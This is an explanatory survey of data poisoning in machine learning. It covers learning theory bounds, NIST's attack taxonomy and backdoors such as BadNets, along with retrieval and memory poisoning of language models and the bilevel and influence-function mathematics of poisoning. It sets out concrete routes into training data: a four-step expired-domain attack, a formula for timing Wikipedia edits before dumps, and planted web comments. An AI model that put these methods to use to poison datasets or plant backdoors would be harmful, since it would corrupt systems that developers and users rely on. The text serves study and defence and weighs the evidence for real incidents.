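# Data poisoning and the attack surface of machine-learning systems

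## How attacks on training differ from attacks on a finished model

Data poisoning means manipulating the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the trained system does something its developer did not intend. In machine learning, developers collect examples and a training procedure derives a decision rule from them, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The software then applies the rule to new cases. Spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and chatbots are all built this way. Anyone who supplies some of the examples can therefore influence the rule. An attacker with access to the trained model can instead change the model directly.

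The better-known attacks on AI systems target a finished model rather than its training. Someone alters a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit sign, or words a request so that a chatbot drops its restrictions. The attacker is looking for an input that the model handles badly.

### From examples to a deployed model

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, lay out the learning pipeline with a network intrusion detector, a program that sorts network events into normal traffic and break-ins. It starts from data, a collection of past events x. Each event carries a label y, here "normal" or "intrusion". A loss function then puts a number on how wrong a prediction is: zero when the prediction matches the label, larger as it gets worse. A common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Optimisation is the search for the rule f with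 the smallest total loss over the whole training set S:

f* = the f that minimises the sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in S

Training adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model outputs for any input. When training ends, the developer usually freezes these numbers and deploys the model.

S is the only evidence about the world in that formula, so changing S moves the minimum. The method also assumes that future cases will resemble the training cases, which statisticians call stationarity, and an attacker can deliberately violate that assumption.

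Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the pipeline several times. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus, much of it from the open internet. It needs no human labeller because the text that comes next is the label, so anyone whose web page ends up in the corpus has written both the example and its label. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using smaller sets of model answers and human preferences.

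A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence it. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of software flaws. Under this definition, vulnerabilities can come from design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as well as from bugs, so a model that learned the wrong thing from bad data can have one even if its code is flawless.

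### One choice or two

Write θ for the parameters and f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x. With a finished model, θ is fixed and the attacker has one thing to choose:

find x such that f(x; θ) is the output the attacker wants

This is an inference-time attack. When the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, the name is evasion. Now give the attacker some influence over training. They can make a change δ to the training data D, and they choose a pair:

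find (δ, x) such that f(x; Train(D + δ)) is the output the attacker wants

Data poisoning is an attack in which the attacker's change, δ, may add, change or remove training examples. If the attacker instead changes the parameters themselves, or the updates to them that other machines send, the attack is model poisoning and the model computes f(x; θ + δ). Both are training-time attacks in the sense that they happen before anyone uses the model.

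Setting δ to zero recovers the evasion problem, so this attacker keeps all the old options and also gains more freedom in choosing x. An evader has to exploit mistakes the model already makes, and the input that triggers one usually carries some trace of the search. A poisoner can choose x in advance and carry out the whole attack through δ. That x may be an unaltered email or a question from someone who has never heard of the attacker, so a filter that inspects inputs for tampering would find none. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) explicitly assumes this in its poisoning experiments, which leave the test data untouched and confine the attack to the training set.

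A poisoner has more freedom than an evader but must act early, often without seeing the rest of the data and without the quick feedback an evader gets from querying a live model.

### A detector with one parameter

Suppose a simple detector gives each file a suspicion score, and training sets a threshold midway between the average score of the benign files and the average score of the malicious ones. If the developer has 100 benign files averaging 2 and 100 malicious files averaging 8, the threshold is 5. An attacker's file that scores 6 is therefore caught.

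To evade this detector, the attacker must change the file until it scores below 5, which may take a lot of work or stop the file from working. To poison the detector, the attacker adds 50 points to the training set, each scoring 14 and labelled benign. The benign average becomes (100 × 2 + 50 × 14) / 150 = 6. The malicious average is still 8, so the threshold moves to 7 and the original file now passes unchanged.

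| | Benign average | Malicious average | Threshold | File scoring 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training set | 2 | 8 | 5 | caught |
| With 50 poisoned points | 6 | 8 | 7 | passes |

The attacker needs fewer than fifty points. The file gets through once the benign average exceeds 4, and 21 points at 14 are enough to do that. A single point at 205 is also enough, because one extreme value can move an average by any amount. These poisons are crude, and anyone who plotted the training data would wonder why files marked benign score so far above the malicious ones.

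The damage could still be hard to notice. If few ordinary files score between 5 and 7, the detector's accuracy on a clean test set barely changes. The poisoning is also indiscriminate, since it lets through every malicious file in that range, not only the attacker's. An attacker with write access to the deployed model could have changed the threshold from 5 to 7 directly, without touching the training data, which would be a minimal example of model poisoning.

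A detector whose only parameter is a threshold can't learn exceptions to its rule. A neural network can, because it has millions or billions of parameters, and this makes backdoors possible. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and rarely or never appears otherwise. An equivalent rule for the detector would be "flag anything above 5, unless the file contains this one string".

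### From malicious errors to backdoors

The theory is older than the practical attacks. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his mathematical model of learning to allow for errors in the examples, including errors chosen by an adversary. Kearns and Li studied such errors systematically in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). In their model, each example has a fixed probability β of being replaced by anything an adversary chooses. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They asked how large β can get before no algorithm can learn successfully.

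*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the now standard result that no nontrivial class of rules is learnable to within error ε once the share of malicious examples, β, reaches ε/(1 + ε), however many examples the learner collects. To see why, suppose two candidate rules disagree only on a region that holds a share ε of all cases. Honest examples from that region arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε. If the adversary uses all its examples to copy those cases with the opposite label, then at β = (1 − β)ε the learner sees each label equally often and cannot tell which rule is true. Solving for β gives ε/(1 + ε). A developer who wants at most 1% error can therefore tolerate slightly under 1% malicious examples in the worst case.

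Random errors are far easier to handle than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with benign noise, in which each label flips independently with some probability below one half. Many efficient algorithms can be adapted to tolerate this benign noise.

The malicious-error bound is a worst case over both adversaries and data, so it does not predict what a given attack will do to a given model. It is also a poor measure of backdoors because it considers only overall error. Kearns and Li count a learned rule as good if that error stays below ε, and they point out that a learner can safely ignore cases too rare to contribute much to it. A backdoor acts on these rare cases. If its trigger appears in one input in a million, a model can meet the standard and still do whatever the attacker wants on that input.

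In 2006, Barreno and colleagues brought this distinction into computer security. They called attacks that alter training causative and those that only probe or analyse the finished learner exploratory. They also separated integrity attacks, which get intrusions classified as normal, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that administrators switch the system off, and they placed attacks on a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate. They warned in particular about online learners, which keep training on incoming data, because an attacker can shift them gradually and the drift may be hard to notice.

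Working attacks on worm detectors appeared in 2006, and on email filters in 2008. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker sends spam full of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam, and then blocks the messages its user wants.

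Battista Biggio and colleagues framed poisoning as an optimisation problem in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine separates two classes of points with a boundary, and the attack computes where a new training point would damage that boundary most. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single inserted point raised the error to between 15% and 20% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the algorithm and its training data, which few real attackers would have.

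Most of these early attacks made a learner perform worse, which users could notice if the drop was large enough. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attack that was harder to detect. Training a neural network took so much computation that many users outsourced it or started from someone else's pretrained model. The paper showed that a malicious trainer could return a network that had state-of-the-art accuracy on the customer's own test samples but misbehaved only on inputs the attacker chose. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and relabels those images as the target class, so the network learns to associate the patch with that class. The customer's ordinary accuracy test, the obvious check to run on a delivered model, does not reveal the attack.

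### NIST's 2025 taxonomy

By the 2020s the field had several overlapping vocabularies, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to standardise. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) contains the current version of NIST's terminology. It covers predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots. For each, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge, and by the stage of machine learning at which the attack takes place.

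The goals extend the distinction Barreno and colleagues drew. An availability attack degrades the system for everyone, as the spam-filter attack did. An integrity attack makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the model. Availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but an integrity attack on a handful of inputs may not.

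Capability covers what the attacker can touch, and it does most of the work in telling attacks apart.

| Capability | What the attacker can change | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the training examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model control | The parameters, or the updates sent to them | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals |
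| Source code control | The training code or the libraries it uses | Backdoors, particularly when someone else runs the training |
| Testing data control | Inputs to the deployed model | Evasion; presenting a backdoor's trigger |
| Query access | Only the attacker's own queries | Black-box evasion, direct prompt injection, copying a model |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model reads while running | Indirect prompt injection |

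NIST also lists "label limit" among the attacker's capabilities, although it is a restriction. The attacker can supply examples, but someone else labels them. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware service, but antivirus tools label it. An attacker under this restriction needs clean-label poisons, which are examples whose labels look correct to a human checker.

An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know the training data, architecture and training settings, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and may only be able to send queries. Anything in between is grey-box, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attackers mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. The attack on support vector machines was white-box. Submitting wrongly labelled examples is a black-box method, but it may take many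 of them.

Backdoor attacks can involve both training and deployment. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, because the trigger has to be planted during training and then appear in a later input. That requirement is too strict as a general rule. Their own discussion of generative models includes poisoning that makes a model answer badly when a query contains a certain word or phrase. If that phrase is a company's name, ordinary users will type it themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to control any queries.

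Attacks can also be classified by the direction of influence between data and models, as Wang and Luan (2026) do in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. They put poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks in one class because in each, data acts on a model. This classification helps to show how attacks interact. For example, they cite work in which poisoning makes it easier to discover whether a given record was in the training set. It is less useful for anyone who has to clean up after an attack, because it groups jailbreaks, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, with poisoning, which alters them.

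### Poisoned context

The word "poisoning" is also used for attacks that never touch training. Many deployed language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context, the text it reads before answering. An attacker who can add documents to the store can steer the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answers to chosen questions, and Phantom, which needs only one crafted document. Researchers call this knowledge base poisoning, but NIST classifies it as indirect prompt injection and lists resource control as the capability the attacker needs.

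When an attacker plants text in the input x of a finished model, the model's parameters θ don't change. To the user, this can look identical to a training attack, because in both cases an innocent question gets a bad answer. But the operator can log the full context, find the offending passage and delete it, and the unchanged model will then answer from whatever is left. After a training attack, deleting the poisoned example from the training set does nothing to a model that has already learned from it.

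Attacks on an agent's memory also count as attacks on a finished model. An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly to carry out a task with tools, and some agents save notes in one session and read them back in another. NIST's report mentions memory only in passing, but the same test applies. Wiping the memory removes a malicious note, even though the note can persist for months and shape everything the agent does, and so seem like something the model has learned.

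This distinction holds only while text from the model's context stays out of training. If a developer collects conversation logs, retrieved pages or saved notes and trains the next model on them, any attacker's text they contain moves from the input x into the training set D, and the attack becomes data poisoning.

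## How attackers get data into a training set

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training data, and then measure the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could gain that ability. The answer depends on who can write to a source, when the developer collects from it, and what checks happen between the writing and the collection.

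| Route | Who can write | When the developer collects | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web pages | Whoever controls the page or its domain | At each crawl, or whenever someone downloads a list of addresses | Automated quality filters |
| Editable reference sites | Almost anyone | At scheduled snapshots | Volunteer editors, who may act too late |
| Public comments | Anyone the site allows to post | At the next crawl | Site moderation, then automated filters |
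| User feedback and ratings | Any user, including fake accounts | Continuously or in batches | Abuse detection |
| Contractor labels | Hired annotators | During a labelling project | Duplicate labels and questions with known answers |
| Third-party fine-tuning sets | The publisher, or anyone who takes over its account | At download | Often only the publisher's reputation |
| Output copied from other models | Whoever trained or poisoned the other model | When the developer queries it | Filters on the answers |

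### Buying expired domains

Most of the large public image datasets contain no images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion web addresses with a caption for each. The pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems, so anyone who wants to train on them downloads them from the original websites, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of those websites have new owners. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer saw one picture at an address and a later downloader gets another. It takes four steps:

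1. Download the public list and extract the domain names.
2. Look up which domains have expired and are for sale.
3. Rank them by the number of listed images per dollar, or pick those whose images have useful captions.
4. Buy the domains and serve poisoned images at the listed addresses.

The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when. They can't change the captions, which are stored in the list itself, but they can choose which captions to exploit. For example, to make a model mistake a particular photo for an apple, they could find 1,000 entries whose captions mention apples and serve that photo for each one.

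Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images. They altered only images at addresses on domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total. The image model they trained on the altered copy gave the attacker's label to 60% of the ten targeted photos. A variant meant to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as sexual content worked on about 90% of its targets. Each target required altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

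At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar collection. A budget of $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces from 2014. Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have lapsed, but $1,000 could buy 0.1% of COYO-700M even on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed during the almost one year its makers spent collecting the addresses.

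The attack matters only if people still download the images. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request, and answered it with a "not found" error. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, counting only visitors whose requests closely matched a dataset's list.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, meaning domains that had changed both owner and images since a dataset's release. In CC-3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, they found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could check only a few thousand of the millions of domains in it whose images had changed.

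### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Developers get Wikipedia's text from dumps, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. A malicious edit that is live when the copying program reaches the page stays in that dump for good, even if an editor deletes it from the site a minute later. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random moment has little chance of being copied. An attacker can improve that chance by making the edit just before the program reaches the page, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning poisoning.

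The copying follows a predictable schedule. Several programs run in parallel, and each works through its share of the articles in order of ID number, at much the same speed every time. Wikimedia publishes the start time, so the attacker can calculate:

expected copy time = start of this dump + (copy time in the last dump − start of the last dump)

If the last dump copied an article 7 hours and 40 minutes after the dump began, the attacker expects the same delay this time. Wikimedia doesn't publish the copy time of each article, but an attacker can estimate it from the edit history. The article must have been copied after the last edit that the dump contains and before the first one it lacks, and the edits to neighbouring articles narrow that range. Most of the team's predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

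An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article before the dump copies it, but late enough that editors don't undo the change first. About a third of reversions take more than an hour, which can be enough time for the edit to be copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and smaller editions were often more exposed because their dumps are more predictable. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, rate limits and bans would stop anyone from editing that many pages, so 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through. An attacker targeting one article can try again at the next dump.

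### What the fixes cost

The proposed fix for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of an image that changes completely if a single pixel changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match. This keeps swapped images out of the training set, provided the maintainer computed the hashes before the attacker bought the domain, but it doesn't catch images that were malicious from the start.

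Checking images against their original hashes also throws away a lot of good data, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the check would lose about two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of it, but attackers can craft images that fool such hashes.

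Only some datasets had published hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated their paper in 2024. Six, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, had started doing so, and the team had added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because many users prefer having the extra data. Three large datasets released after the attack became public had no hashes. Two older face datasets had hashes before the team's work, but most popular download scripts didn't check them.

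The attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity checks, but nearly every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack therefore reveals no new kind of flaw. That is true, and it is also true of many of the most common attacks on ordinary software.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order over a full day. Vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, so roughly 90% of articles would be safe from a badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each dump for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Waiting a day would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes, but it would delay each dump and depend on those editors. Neither change would stop an attacker who keeps returning with new accounts or writes falsehoods that editors don't notice. Wikimedia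 acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either fix.

### Posting comments

Most training text for open language models comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of much of the public web. It has no editors to catch a bad page and no trusted original to compare it with. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attacker who owns no websites and only posts comments on other people's. It traces what would happen to those comments in the pipeline behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

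| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The crawled page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

These filters remove most comments by discarding the whole pages that contain them. They score each page as a whole, and a comment of about 37 words barely changes the score. Pages with ordinary comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments.

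A rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the rate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with a comment section. In the study's count of comment platforms, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the rate would fall to about 0.03%.

An attacker would post only on pages that have a comment form. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would need about 6,300 comments to stay up. Software can post that many, but Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites and otherwise simulated the attack on stored pages, so it is unknown how many would get past spam protection on real websites.

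The same analysis ruled out advertising as a route. Advertisers can put content on other people's pages, but the study found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Scripts fill these slots only when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Even with a crawler that did run them, the advertisers' text never reached the extracted page.

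Some developers have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training. Rewriting removed nearly all poison that relied on odd strings, and a planted trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents. But plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

To test whether such claims affect a model, the team pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was short questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. It made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, the word fragments a model reads. The team then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer praising the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped, so a neutral model would score about 50%.

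| Model | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, pretrained | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

The larger model learned much more from the smallest dose of poison, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. When the poison had no "User" and "Assistant" labels and read like ordinary comments, fine-tuning left no measurable effect at 1.3 billion parameters. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than a commercial chatbot. The score also measures a shift in probabilities, which may never affect what a chatbot writes.

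The two halves of the study also use different units. The 0.13% is a share of documents, and a short comment makes up only a small part of a document. If the average page had 750 words, planting a comment on every available page in the crawl would poison about 0.007% of the text. The highest rate in the training experiment is therefore much higher than an attacker could reach by planting comments.

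### A firewall that learns from live traffic

Some systems train directly on what their users do, and those users may include attackers. A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks dangerous ones, usually by matching them against known attacks. *WAPP* (2026) examines a firewall that instead learns from real traffic what each form field normally contains and blocks everything else. Every visitor can add to this training set, and collection can continue indefinitely. At first, only the existing firewall screens the data, so a malicious request that gets past it becomes an example of normal traffic.

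The experiment used the username field of a deliberately insecure practice application, with 990 harmless requests as training data. Rules learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attack strings. When about two requests (0.2%) were poisoned, the rules let through 17% of the attacks on average. They let through half at 0.5% poison and all of them at 1%. All fifteen legitimate test usernames still worked, so users would have had no reason to complain.

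The paper's defence adds several filters. The most effective one allows a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it. With the full defence, the firewall blocked every attack even at 10% poison, but it also rejected twelve of the fifteen legitimate usernames and every legitimate entry in a free-text comment field. Even without poison, the undefended rules for the comment field let through three of the ten attacks, because real comments contain the same punctuation as malicious ones. The exact percentages come from test applications and are a poor guide to production systems, but an operator who learns rules this way still has to choose between letting attackers loosen them and locking out customers.

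### Feedback, labels and borrowed data

Email services have long trained spam filters on the messages users mark as spam or not spam, so spammers can influence the filters by marking messages themselves. Elie Bursztein, then head of anti-abuse research at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts in the preceding months to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. These are among the clearest recorded attacks on training data, although his account doesn't show how much the classifier changed. Attackers could skew chatbots in the same way if developers train them on user ratings. Limiting each account's influence helps only if attackers can't easily create more accounts.

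To poison contractor labels, an attacker has to get hired, bribe an annotator or steal an account. Labelling firms commonly give the same item to several people and mix in questions with known answers. Both checks catch wrong labels, but clean-label poisons are labelled correctly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had correct labels and altered pixels. Human review is therefore a poor safeguard against these poisons, however they enter the training set.

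Developers also download ready-made fine-tuning sets from sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. The publisher can change a set at any time, and so can someone who steals the publisher's password. Developers can guard against later changes by specifying the exact version to download, but, as with image hashes, this doesn't protect against poison already in that version. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be more attractive targets than the big chatbots, because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks.

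Finally, many developers train new models on answers from existing ones. Whoever controls the existing model can shape those answers, and a developer who filters them sees only the behavior that the chosen questions bring out. A backdoor might not be passed on this way, since ordinary questions are unlikely to contain its trigger. But a general slant, such as a preference for one company, would appear in ordinary answers, and the new model could learn it.

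### What attackers have actually done

A working demonstration shows that attackers could use a route, but it doesn't show that any have. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. For most of the well-known campaigns and incidents since 2016, there is no public evidence that a deployed model's parameters changed.

Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that went live on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it down within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published enough about the system to show whether the abuse changed Tay's parameters or only the conversation it was responding to, though people often cite Tay as the first famous case of data poisoning.

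Nightshade, a University of Chicago tool that lets artists alter their images before posting them, has better evidence behind it, though only from the laboratory. An altered image might still look like a dog to a person, while an image generator trained on it picks up features of a cat. The caption stays accurate, so this is a clean-label poison. In its creators' experiments, generators trained on such images drew the wrong things, so the poison did change their parameters. No public evidence shows the same effect in a commercial generator trained on images that artists posted.

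In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to an endless supply of faulty computer code, hoping that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, repeats a claim by The Register's source that the project's members work at major US AI companies. He reports no effect on any model and notes that the companies may be able to filter out the code. Outsiders have little chance of measuring the effect because AI companies rarely discuss poisoning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, according to Rambler's Russian news digest *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, but filters may block these attempts.

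A Reddit group called r/poison had attracted 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary draws on pages the system has just retrieved, so a false page is enough to explain the result, and the episode does not show that the model itself was poisoned.

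The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages, raises the same problem on a larger scale. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that they are meant for AI crawlers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Several chatbots cited Pravda articles, which suggests that they found the claims through live search. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found false claims in only 5% of answers. The study attributed them to gaps in coverage, since a chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find little besides the sites promoting it.

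Neither study shows that the network changed any model's parameters. To show that, researchers would have to get a model to repeat the claims with search switched off, then establish that the claims came from the Pravda sites rather than from the Russian state media those sites copy.

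## How poisoned examples change what a model learns

An attacker who can add examples to a training set still has to predict which parameters training will produce and choose examples that change those parameters in a way that serves the attacker's goal.

### One optimisation inside another

Call the clean data D_c, the poisoned data D_p, and the poisoned share of the whole ρ. The attacker's problem is then:

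choose D_p to maximise A(θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises (1 − ρ) × (average loss on D_c) + ρ × (average loss on D_p)

The first line is the attacker's optimisation, where A, the adversarial objective, measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The second line is ordinary training, which the developer runs without knowing that the data includes D_p. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The attacker usually works under limits, such as a maximum number of poisoned examples or a maximum change to each pixel.

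Different attacks put different things in A:

| Goal | What A rewards | Effect on an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Errors on any input | Accuracy falls noticeably |
| Harm to one subgroup | Errors on inputs from that group | Small if the group is small |
| One chosen error | The attacker's label on one particular input | Almost none |
| Triggered behaviour | The attacker's output when the trigger is present, correct output otherwise | Little or none |

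Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train a model to evaluate each candidate D_p. To improve a candidate, they have to trace each pixel's effect on the final parameters back through every training step. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls this intractable for deep neural networks.

Proving which poisoning attack is worst is hard even for tiny models. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encoded the entire training run of a linear classifier as one mathematical program. They then used a solver to find the most damaging labels to flip among 100 training points. Within an hour, the solver could prove it had found the worst case only for five flips or fewer. The number of possible choices grows from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. The proofs also assume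 one fixed starting point and one fixed order of the data, which a real attacker would rarely know.

Practical attacks therefore only approximate the effect of training on the poisoned data. *MetaPoison* simulates just a couple of training steps and averages over 24 models at different stages of training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that this still takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and they proposed a method that takes less.

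### How far a small dose moves the parameters

When the poisoned share is small, calculus gives an estimate of its effect without any retraining:

Δθ ≈ −ρ H⁻¹ (g_p − g_c)

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters from θ̂, the values that clean training would have produced. A gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and its length is the rate of that rise. The average gradient at θ̂ is g_p for the poisoned examples and g_c for the clean ones. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the clean loss curves upwards around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the many-parameter version of dividing by the curvature. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient to reduce the loss.

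The formula follows because the total gradient is zero at a minimum. Poisoning adds ρ(g_p − g_c) to that total, moving the parameters by Δθ adds about HΔθ, and the new minimum is where these two changes cancel. When poisoned examples replace clean ones, g_c is the average gradient over the examples they replace. If the attacker only adds examples, g_c is the average over the whole clean set, which is zero at θ̂. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) took this idea from statistics, where it dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and applied it to neural networks.

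Take the simple malware detector again, and treat the average score of its benign files as the parameter θ. The average is the value that minimises the squared error (θ − y)² over the files' scores y. With 100 clean files averaging 2, θ̂ is 2. The attacker adds 50 points at 14, so ρ is 1/3. The gradient of the squared error is 2(θ − y), which at θ̂ averages 0 for the clean files and −24 for the poison. The second derivative, H, is 2. So:

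Δθ = −(1/3) × (1/2) × (−24 − 0) = 4

The new average is 6, and the estimate is exact here because every example's loss has the same curvature. Poison usually changes the curvature too. Suppose a model predicts y = θx with loss ½(θx − y)², every clean example has x = 1 and y = 1, and every poisoned one has x = 3 and y = −3. Training on the clean data gives θ̂ = 1, where the curvature H is 1 and the poisoned examples' average gradient g_p is 18.

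| Poisoned share | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| 1% | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| 10% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

At 10% the estimate is almost twice the true value. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out more generally that a first-order estimate can be inaccurate when a whole group of training examples changes at once, and they add second-order terms to correct it.

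In a model with many parameters, H⁻¹ also determines which poisons are efficient. The clean examples keep the parameters from moving far in directions where the clean loss rises steeply. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, a small push from the poison moves the parameters a long way and hardly affects the fit to clean data. Koh and Liang found that their own attacks worked by pushing the parameters in these flat directions.

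The formula assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. Koh and Liang tested it on a network with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished training. They removed influential training examples one at a time and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. That is a good result for such a small network, but it doesn't establish much about a model with billions of parameters. The Hessian of a model that large is also too big to write out, since even ten million parameters would give it 100 trillion entries, so programs compute only its product with a given vector.

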